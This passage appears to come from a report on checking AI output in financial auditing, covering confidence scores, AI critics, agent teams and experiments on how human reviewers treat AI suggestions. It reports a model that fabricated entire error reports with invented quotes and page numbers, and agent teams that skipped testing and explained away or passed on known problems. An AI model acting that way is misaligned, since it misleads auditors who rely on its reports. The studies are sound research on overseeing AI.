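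*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) tested models that read financial charts and documents. Several methods that only query the model ranked answers fairly well by likely correctness but were overconfident. Their calibration errors were 0.25 to 0.58, meaning their scores were off by 25 to 58 percentage points on average. Only methods trained on the model's internal activity produced scores reliable enough to use with a threshold.

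Some scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to each word or part of a word as it writes. These measure the model's confidence in its next word, which has little to do with whether the scan was readable. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) points out that a model can copy out garbled text with high confidence.

Jin and colleagues got much better results with a score that combines several signals: whether the print is legible and matches a separate text scan, whether the value sits where similar documents usually have it, whether it obeys the rules, and whether a second model reads the same value. The score's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.997, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the models' own stated confidence. Agreement between two models was therefore useful, unlike agreement between five runs of one model.

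To set a threshold, a firm needs test documents with known answers that were not used to build the score. Suppose it wants at most 5% of the approved figures to be wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the tool approves 400 test figures, of which 12 (3%) are wrong. Allowing for chance, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. At 0.80, the tool approves 600 figures, of which 30 (5%) are wrong, but the true rate could be nearly 7%, so the firm chooses 0.90. If it tries many thresholds, it needs stronger evidence for each one, because one of them may appear to meet the 5% limit by chance.

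Jin and colleagues used a method that makes this correction. The table shows the share of fields that could be approved without human review using each score. For stated confidence, it shows the better of the two models' results.

| Documents | Model's own confidence, at most 10% wrong | Combined score, at most 10% wrong | Combined score, at most 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6% | 49% | 28% |
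| Synthetic invoices | 7.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising order forms | 2.9% | 71% | 41% |

These are large gains, but one wrong field in 20 would still be far too many for most audit uses. The guarantee also holds only while new documents resemble the test set, and the position check is of little use on the first invoice from a new supplier. Jin and colleagues propose regularly rechecking approved fields, which would supply fresh known answers.

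One threshold won't suit every figure under the review rule worked out earlier. A score calibrated for small pieces of text may not be calibrated for the whole document, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). If a working paper has 20 figures, each with a 99% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 82%.

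### A second model as critic

A critic is a model that reads another model's output and either accepts it or lists its faults. It can look for errors of meaning that quotes and sums don't reveal, but it finds some kinds much more easily than others. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, gave a critic 3,654 wrong answers to questions about US company filings. It missed about 22% of them:

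| Kind of wrong answer | Missed by the critic |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered regulation | 5% |
| Wrong number | 7% |
| Wrong date or period | 11% |
| Wrong person, company or other entity | 18% |
| Inference the filing doesn't support | 26% |
| Error of reasoning | 38% |

The critic was better at noticing small changes to a correct answer than answers that were entirely different from it. This is worrying for draft conclusions, where the model may have written a fluent argument of its own.

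The critic's overall accuracy was 80%, but about 89% of the test answers were wrong, so a program that flagged every answer would have been more accurate. Chen and colleagues then rewrote the instructions and reached 96%, but their new critic also had the correct answer, which an auditor wouldn't have.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) found that, in Korean finance, leading models could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But they struggled to judge whether the documents contained an answer, and they often missed slight changes to financial terms.

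A model's instructions affect how many errors it finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research manuscripts with 145 known errors. They found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when asked to verify the contents. With the ordinary request, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a rise described as a fall. An audit tool that only asks a model whether a working paper is good may therefore find few errors.

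Newer models find more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) seeded 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Auditors face the same difficulty with a missing note or an undisclosed loan, and may need a checklist of what the financial statements should include.

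GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors. Nobody checked whether the others were correct, so the test gives no false-alarm rate.

### A critic that invented its findings

In *When Auditors Fabricate* (September 2026), Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues describe a worse outcome than a missed error. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers on supply chains and medicine: a misspelled word, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the 180 errors in 60 of the papers.

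| Test | Papers | Seeded errors | Found | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 19–81% |
| Small batches | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 42–75% |
| Large batches | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) | 1–7% |

In the large batches, the model returned tidy tables of findings with page numbers, supposed quotes and reasons, but most of the findings were made up, and the model didn't report any difficulty. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers. The made-up findings resembled the absurd phrases the model was supposed to look for. An auditor who read only the tables could not have told them from real results.

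In the single papers and small batches, the model found 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the misspellings and half of the reversed claims. Reversed claims are the most like real audit errors, but those tests included only 12. Of the 60 absurd phrases, 37 were the same one, "dolphin choir".

The single-paper result depends on two papers. The model found all three errors in one and none in the other, where it also reported six that the researchers hadn't planted. The difference between 50% and 60% is therefore meaningless. The drop in the large batches is far too big to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The researchers submitted the 48 papers in six batches of eight, and one of the small batches had seven papers and a detection rate of 71%, so one more paper per batch seems unlikely to explain the drop.

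Parekh and colleagues identify another possible cause. They gave the model web links instead of the papers' text, so it may have failed to open the papers and written a report anyway. They also ran each test only once, on the free version of one model. The study is good evidence that a critic can fabricate a whole review, but 2.8% isn't a reliable estimate of how often critics find errors in large jobs.

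Their remedies are sensible whatever the cause. They recommend small batches and a further test that compares links with text placed directly in the prompt. Software should search the source for every phrase that the critic reports and reject a finding if the phrase isn't there. It should also detect incomplete work, because the model may not report it. The search would have removed the findings about the squirrel and the toaster with almost no effort, but it would not have found the 140 errors that the model missed.

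### Models that judge their own work

The cheapest critic is the model that wrote the output, but the evidence suggests that models are too lenient with their own mistakes.

A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure fairly, because the model may have written better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that simple comparisons can mix this bias with real differences in quality. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids the problem by looking only at wrong answers. Several models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told who had written them. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

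In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often answers were right if a checking model had accepted them. If a model is right 80% of the time and 90% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is ten percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check themselves while they work, so a second check adds little.

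Some of AI critics' apparent favouritism toward their own text may be a preference for AI writing in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If that is right, using a different model as the critic won't make comparisons between an AI draft and an auditor's draft fairer.

### A different model with the same mistakes

Adding a second model as a reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first model missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 43% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%.

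Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors per review than Claude (20–24% against 27%). Most of the reviewers' findings matched no seeded error, though some of these may have been real faults. The texts were in Korean, an automatic matcher decided what counted as found, and the 57% came from one of the more favourable pairings.

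Other research suggests that a second model may catch fewer errors than hoped, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Some grading models especially overrated models from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

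The main weakness of voting among models is shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84% of the questions, less than the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98%.

If a firm investigates a flag from any model instead of putting flags to a vote, only one model has to detect an error. Litvak's systems together found 93 errors this way. Running the same model three times found no extra errors. The drawback is that there are more flags to check, since the 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on ten papers.

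The case for using a different model as the critic is good but modest. Song's and Lu's results favour a critic from another family, provided that it is at least as capable as the model it reviews. A firm should follow up flags from either model, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the output is correct.

### Teams of agents

In a system with many agents, some can review the others' work, but this may not make the team more careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so they had to choose between safety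 and cost. Each team had a manager and eight programmers who worked on separate parts of the job.

The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves or how the team did on another job.

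Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients and less likely to try to fix the problem when they found it. Some explained the problem away or left it to others. Accounting for these differences cut the gap in the sepsis task from 24 points across all the models to 4. The link between these differences and the gap was weaker in the news task.

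Mutual critique didn't reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everyone, then repeated all three with instructions to focus on safety. A group chat helped some models a little. The most reliable arrangement was naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In the sepsis task, adding the lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and adding both the lead and the written requirements raised it by 32.

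None of this was audit work, and a hard choice between safety and cost is different from a misread invoice. All the models came from one company. But teams of audit agents could plausibly fail in the same way. If one agent reads Larkfell's contracts, another tests sales and a third drafts the conclusion, each can do its own part properly while none checks whether the delivery note supports the final figure. A firm could make one agent responsible for tracing a sample of conclusions back to the original documents, and let it reopen any earlier step.

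## Experiments on human reviewers

Most of the safeguards described so far end with human review, and researchers can test how well reviewers perform. They give reviewers material with known errors, randomly assign them to groups that differ in one condition, and count the errors each group catches. Reviewers also have to act on the errors they notice, and some don't.

### Auditors reviewing each other's work

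Audit firms relied on review long before they had AI. A junior prepares a working paper, a senior checks it and a manager checks it again. Bamber and Ramsay's *Workpaper Reviews* reports that managers spend more than half their time on review.

Researchers have tested reviewers by planting mechanical errors in working papers, such as a column that doesn't add up, and conceptual errors, such as a test that could never reveal the problem the auditor was worried about. In 1994, Ramsay found that managers were better at spotting conceptual errors and seniors at spotting mechanical ones. Seniors, in turn, do better than staff auditors (the most junior grade) on conceptual errors and worse on mechanical ones. A senior paired with a staff auditor finds errors more accurately than two seniors or two staff auditors, presumably because the two tend to miss different things.

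Bamber and Ramsay (1997), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, report that specialised reviews did not improve efficiency. They also note that the professional literature advised firms to have each rank look only for the errors it finds best, but surveys suggested that many firms had every reviewer look for everything. Those firms may have been right. A firm that leaves mechanical errors to software and tells its people to think only about concepts is also assuming that specialisation helps, though software costs less than a senior.

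Reviewers also seem to learn from preparing audit work themselves. In a dissertation, Carrasco (2016) had some staff auditors prepare basic audit tests before they reviewed working papers, while others only reviewed. Those who had prepared tests found more of the seeded mechanical errors. If AI takes over the preparation, junior auditors will get less of this practice. Staff in the study also did better when a high-ranking auditor was physically present.

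A firm cannot simply rely on how sure reviewers say they are. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that staff and senior auditors were overconfident about the errors they reported, both mechanical and conceptual.

In He and colleagues' benchmark, too, people working without AI missed many of the seeded errors.

### Checking figures attributed to an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested people on a task much like checking figures that a tool has extracted from a client's documents. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. On each screen, the crowdworkers saw one figure from the table, were told it came from an AI, and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand, modelling the errors on ones that language models had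 made in earlier work.

| Error in the figure | Similar error at Larkfell | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confused digits | A £54,000 invoice total becomes £51,000 | 82% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | Last year's revenue appears as this year's | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules on what to count | A repair bill counts as equipment | 31% |

Participants missed more than two-thirds of the errors that broke the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Knowing where to find a rule evidently didn't mean they understood it. In the chain of checks worked out earlier, the gap between 77% and 31% made the difference between 92 remaining errors and 157.

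In one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure for the company BlackBerry. To confirm it, they had to know about two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, which is only somewhat better than they would have done by rejecting everything without looking. That approach would have been right 57% of the time, because four of the seven tables Beck and colleagues scored contained an error.

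The researchers also varied three conditions at random. In one, half the participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra typing led people to flag fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). That advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The abstract mentions only the missed errors. These still matter to an auditor, because a missed error usually does much more harm than a needless second look. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by approving a figure.

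A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants may have thought it too small or out of reach. The researchers also suspect that people were already trying and that the task was hard. Participants did equally well on the later tables whether the AI had been right or wrong on all of the first three.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may have some other trait that makes them better at the task. Even so, a firm might be cautious about having its most enthusiastic AI users review AI output.

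Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. A firm that logs how long reviewers spend on each item could spot someone who clicks through everything, but these averages suggest that it couldn't use the times to tell which items were wrong.

The published version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), reaches the same main conclusions. Neither version includes a group that did the task without an AI suggestion. The experiment therefore measures how many errors people catch, but can't establish whether the AI's suggestion made them worse at catching them.

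### What changes when the AI speaks first

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment where people chose between job applicants with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but they adopted the AI's bias when they received them. When that bias was severe, they followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time.

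This is a concern for anyone who relies on human review to catch bias. The participants weren't tax officials or auditors, but a person who approves an AI's selection of taxpayers could be swayed in much the same way.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compares how teachers respond to the same grading mistake when it is attributed to an AI or to a colleague. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to either another teacher or an AI. In one version of the exercise, four of the five answers were right and the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right and the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers received a list showing which answers were right. They then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured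 how far it was from the fair one.

| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate a 22% increase in the gap, using a regression that adjusts for differences such as the teacher's subject, county and age. The raw averages in the table differ by about 14%.

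The label made no detectable difference for the lenient grade. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but an analysis of both cases together found a significant difference between them.

The largest failure in the table is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure that someone else has already suggested, and it has little to do with AI. Teachers had the right answers in front of them, but even when a colleague had proposed the harsh grade, they ended up 1.38 points away from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original three-point error. An audit tool that shows its answer first will probably anchor the reviewer even if nobody mentions AI. The experiment therefore gives some support to the FRC's advice to form an independent view before looking at the output, although it didn't test that remedy.

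It is less certain why the AI label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence when it comes from a machine. But they write in one passage that teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases, and in another that the AI label went with higher perceived ability when the grade was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

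Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI grade. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they fit Beck and colleagues' finding that people who like AI miss more of its errors. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says training should show people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just tell them that AI can be wrong. The team is developing such a course for teachers.

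If auditors behave the same way, they may accept an AI's warnings too readily but check no less carefully than usual when it reports no problem. In auditing the accounts of a company like Larkfell, this is safer than the opposite tendency, because a needless warning wastes time, while a false reassurance can hide a misstatement. But it is worse for a taxpayer whom a tool has wrongly scored as high risk, because the auditor may be too quick to accept the score.

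### Seeing a red flag and leaving it alone

Sceptical judgement means noticing a problem, and sceptical action means doing something about it. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Blum and Hatfield on how the two differ. An experiment with practising auditors found that a small change in their relationship with a tool could affect what they did without detectably affecting what they noticed.

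Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, asked 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with an average of four and a half years' experience, to decide whether a company's sales figure looked reasonable. Most of the auditors had five charts. Four charts were consistent with the reported growth in sales. The fifth showed that measures such as the number of employees and the floor space had fallen sharply, which is a warning sign of fraud because these measures don't usually fall like this when sales are growing.

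Li and colleagues randomly assigned the auditors to groups. One group helped develop a set of charts. Another received the same charts and learned that a colleague named Sam had made them. Others received Sam's charts with a memo describing the hours he had spent choosing data, checking its reliability and drawing the charts. A final group had no charts and worked from the underlying data. The researchers told everyone that the budget was nearly spent and the client's filing deadline was close, so further work would have a downside.

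| Group | Wanted more testing | Pursued the red flag itself |
|---|---|---|
| Helped develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |
| Had no charts | Not significantly different from 26% | 53% |

The right-hand column counts auditors who would test the red flag, ask the client's managers about it or tell their own manager. An auditor could want more testing for another reason, so the two columns may differ. NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, combines the two measures when it says that 54% of those who developed the charts wanted more work and went to their boss or to management.

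Auditors who had helped to develop the charts were more willing to do further testing, although the groups did not differ significantly in whether they noticed the red flag or in how confident they were that someone should investigate it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to "psychological ownership", the feeling that the test and the responsibility for its findings are one's own. The auditors who had helped to develop the charts reported somewhat more of this feeling, and a statistical analysis linked it to their greater willingness to test further.

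The memo is a simple remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. It raised the share of auditors who pursued the red flag from 21% to 47%. The share who wanted more testing rose from 26% to 34%, which NC State presents as a substantial improvement but which could easily be chance. The memo's benefit also appeared only among the more empathetic half of the auditors, and that result comes from splitting an already small sample, in which most groups had only about 35 people.

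Auditors in the experiment also did little actual test development. They wrote down what data they would use, read about the many hours they had supposedly spent, and drew one chart with no red flag. They then received the same five charts as everyone else. Real development might create a stronger sense of ownership, or it might make auditors defensive about a test that later proves faulty.

Auditors without charts pursued the red flag at least as well as any other group, but they opened the raw data more often and spent longer with it, averaging 759 seconds compared with 535 for those who had developed the charts. The charts therefore saved work without improving the outcome, and the outcome was worse when auditors inherited the charts without a memo.

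Li and colleagues tested charts rather than AI, but they expect auditors to get most of their AI tools from central teams. Prompts that a central team has tested and set in advance probably make the output more reliable, but they may also leave the auditor feeling that the output, and any problem in it, belongs to someone else.

### False alarms, prefilled ratings and impressive tools

In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) varied how often a data tool's earlier flags had been false alarms. Auditors responded to a red flag with less professional scepticism when the false-alarm rate was high.

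The calculation for a chain of checks used a fixed detection rate for the reviewer, however many false alarms came first. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' result suggests that the rate falls as false alarms accumulate. A firm that lowers a threshold to catch more errors might gain less than it expects, because reviewers take each flag less seriously.

The same experiment tested consistent rewards for scepticism, in which auditors are rewarded for following up a red flag whether or not they find a misstatement. The usual alternative is to praise auditors when they find one and complain about the budget when they don't. A later version of the paper's title describes the effects of false alarms and consistent rewards as "countervailing".

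*Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* concerns working papers with last year's risk ratings already filled in. Auditors using them are more likely to leave the old rating in place even when the risk has changed. This can happen without AI, but an AI tool that drafts the whole working paper fills in many more boxes than a form copied from last year, and can give reasons that look specific to the client.

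According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, auditors who see a data tool as sophisticated may let that impression affect unrelated judgements. The researchers advise firms to be careful about how they promote new technology, and to train auditors to recognise which features of a tool are relevant to the audit. Gies Business (2025) reports related work by Ulla and Commerford, who found that a firm's description of how adaptable its AI is influences how far people rely on the AI's estimates. A firm can therefore change how much its auditors trust a tool without changing the tool, which gives it a reason to keep marketing language out of the instructions.

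### When auditors believe the AI too little

In the experiments described so far, people accepted AI output or ignored warnings too readily. Auditors can also reject good evidence because it came from an AI. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a computer's advice more than the same advice from a person.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their paper, describes how 170 senior auditors from the four largest firms audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that customers may not repay. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the allowance was too low and that earnings were therefore $28 million too high. The bank's managers had valued the property behind the loans using only the two most optimistic of three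 price indices, and they didn't want to change anything.

Half the auditors learned that the contrary evidence came from their firm's human specialists, and half that it came from its AI system. The evidence and the language about its reliability were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied how the bank had made its estimate. In one version, it applied market data uniformly to all the loans. In the other, it left more to the judgement of its loan officers. The auditors then proposed a correction to the accounts.

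| How the bank made its estimate | Average correction, human specialists | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors whose evidence came from the AI proposed a correction little more than half as large as the other auditors did. When the bank had relied on its staff's judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. The systematic method looked more objective but was no less open to manipulation, since the managers could still choose which price indices to use.

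This pattern is somewhat fragile. The researchers left out 29 people who answered questions about the set-up incorrectly. When everyone was included, the difference in the AI's effect between the bank's methods was no longer statistically significant. It is reasonable to leave out people who hadn't taken in which version they were reading, but a result that depends on leaving them out needs repeating. Only 4% of the participants had worked with an AI system on an audit, so auditors who now use such tools every week may react differently.

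### An exercise that made auditors more receptive

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, think auditors' aversion to AI is partly self-protection. Experienced auditors tend to rank analytical thinking among their strongest skills and advanced data analytics among their weakest. When their firm keeps praising the skills they lack, they may protect their self-regard by belittling advice that relies on those skills.

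To test this, the researchers asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. The auditors then considered an aggressive discount rate that a client's managers had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into today's money, and a lower rate gives a higher value. In every case, a valuation specialist warned that the rate was aggressive. Apart from the writing topic, only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI varied.

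Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the AI-heavy advice and thought the specialist less competent, but those who had written about their strongest skills did not. A second experiment added a neutral group that wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did. Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports that the researchers ran the experiments in person with pen and paper, at audit firms and training events in the Netherlands, to keep participants from being distracted.

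In this case, doubting the AI did not make auditors more sceptical of management. The specialist's advice challenged management's aggressive figure, so auditors who dismissed it ended up closer to that figure. Peecher and colleagues suggest that firms should reinforce traditional audit skills alongside AI training. According to Moone, they also suggest replacing the word "upskilling", which implies that people lack expertise, with "skill building". Experiments support the writing exercise, but it is a guess whether changing the vocabulary would have the same effect.

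A more serious limitation is that the specialist's advice was always sound, so the experiment could not test whether the exercise also makes auditors more receptive to bad AI advice. If it does, a firm that introduced the exercise because its auditors ignored a reliable tool could make them more likely to accept errors from other tools.

### How both problems can exist in the same firm

In each experiment, many people took the course that demanded the least of them, so the results don't show simply that auditors trust AI too much or too little. Beck's crowdworkers could agree with the AI by pressing a button, and many accepted its output. In Commerford's experiment, agreeing with the AI meant telling a confident client that its earnings were too high, and many participants set the AI's evidence aside. Following up what the charts showed would have taken time that Li's auditors didn't have,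 and many of them set that evidence aside too.

Convenience can't be the whole explanation, because Commerford's other auditors faced the same confident client with a human specialist's evidence and proposed larger corrections. Perhaps an AI's evidence is easier to dismiss when the client offers a respectable reason to do so. If so, whether the client offers a competing explanation would matter as much as people's general opinion of AI.

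It might also help to explain why the teachers and the auditors seemed to react in opposite ways. When a harsh judgement came from an AI, teachers were more likely to leave it alone, while auditors gave it less weight in assessing the client's accounts. But the teachers had nobody arguing for a higher grade, while the auditors had a management team defending the accounts with a method and some data. This is a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including country, profession and date.

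An audit of Larkfell could easily include both problems. A junior might accept the AI tool's reading of 200 invoices because the figures look fine and the next task is waiting. A partner might set aside the firm's AI estimate of how much stock will never sell because the finance director has a neat spreadsheet that supports a smaller allowance. Both mistakes would make the accounts less reliable, but general advice to trust AI less would help only with the junior's, since the partner already trusts it too little.

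### More wary or more discerning

A reviewer who catches more errors may have become better at telling right from wrong, or may simply be flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell wrong items from right ones as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer is guessing. Here are three invented reviewers, each of whom checks 1,000 figures of which 20 are wrong.

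| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors found | Correct figures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 16 | 196 |
| Trusting | 50% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 10 | 45 |
| More able | 80% | 4.6% | 2.5 | 16 | 45 |

The wary and trusting reviewers are equally good at the task and differ only in how much doubt they need before they flag a figure. The firm would like a reviewer who is better at the task, but many remedies might only make a trusting reviewer wary.

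Requiring a correction in Beck's experiment seems to have made people more trusting, since they caught fewer errors and also raised fewer false alarms. Sceptics flagged more figures in general, which was bound to help them when more than half the figures were wrong. With that mix of figures, the wary reviewer in the table would be right 80% of the time and the trusting one about 69%. If only 2% of figures were wrong, the wary reviewer would still be right 80% of the time, but the trusting one would be right about 95% of the time. Sceptics would still catch more errors in an audit, but their overall accuracy might well be lower.

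If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the firm should still prefer the wary reviewer despite the 196 needless checks. But it should know that it is getting more caution, which takes more time.

Sorting the remedies in this way shows how little is known about most of them.

| Remedy or condition | Tested on | Result | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only for a flag, with no correction | Crowdworkers | More errors caught | More false alarms |
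| Small bonus for accuracy | Crowdworkers | No meaningful effect | No meaningful effect |
| Memo on how a colleague built the test | Auditors | More pursued the red flag, with no clear rise in testing | None, as the red flag was genuine |
| Writing about one's strongest skills | Auditors | More weight on AI-supported advice | None, as the advice was always sound |
| Preparing similar work first | Staff auditors | More mechanical errors found | Not part of the main result |

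The trade-off is clearest for the first remedy, because Beck and colleagues measured both its benefits and its drawbacks. A firm considering the memo would also want to know whether it leads auditors to pursue harmless differences. Researchers should next test the self-affirmation exercise by giving half the auditors a specialist whose AI has made a mistake.

### The auditor's next task

Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that auditors who hand a task to generative AI will feel less in control of their work, less competent and less connected to colleagues. They expect this to reduce the auditors' motivation and so worsen their later judgements.

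Their document is a registered proposal, which sets out the predictions and methods before the researchers collect any data, so it has no results. In the first planned experiment, junior auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or prompt an AI to do it. They then answer questions about their motivation and take a short test of whether they stop to think before giving an intuitive answer. The second experiment uses more senior auditors, who do the same kind of task and then a separate piece of audit work. Some will first rank what they find rewarding about their job, which the researchers hope will protect their motivation.

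If the prediction is right, an auditor could make a poorer judgement about something else an hour after the AI did its own task perfectly. Checking the AI's output would miss this harm, and so would experiments that test only whether people catch errors in that output. But the prediction may be wrong, because auditors who no longer have to copy figures between spreadsheets might have more energy for the harder questions.

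### From a short task to an audit team

The difference between crowdworkers and auditors matters most for errors that take knowledge to spot. An auditor who knows the rules on revenue should catch more than 31% of the figures that break them. Expertise should matter less for a misread digit, which anyone can compare with the source. But an auditor may check hundreds of figures late in the evening, while each crowdworker checked only ten tables, so the 82% catch rate for confused digits could be too high for auditors. Beck and colleagues suspect that their task was too short to reveal the effects of fatigue.

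The teachers were experts in the work they judged, and the researchers made the right answer easy to find. This helped isolate the effect of the AI label, but real graders and auditors aren't given a list of correct answers. Goulas and colleagues think that more uncertainty might make people rely more on the AI or think more independently.

Auditors who read a short case come closest to the real population, but they work alone on a fictional client, knowing that nobody will inspect the file and no investor will lose money. Real accountability might make them more careful, as it perhaps did for Carrasco's staff when a high-ranking auditor was in the room. On the other hand, a real client can argue back and withhold documents, and a real budget puts more pressure on an auditor than one described in a case.

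Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. More than half of Beck's scored figures were wrong, every grade the teachers saw was wrong, and the red flag in Li's experiment was genuine for every participant. In an audit, a reviewer may approve dozens of correct outputs before reaching a bad one. People who rarely find errors may stop checking carefully, and none of these three experiments lasted long enough to test that.

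For these reasons, the differences between groups are probably a better guide to audit work than the percentages. Auditors, too, will probably find wrong columns easier to spot than broken rules and flag less if each flag creates more work, but they may not catch 77% of values from the wrong column.

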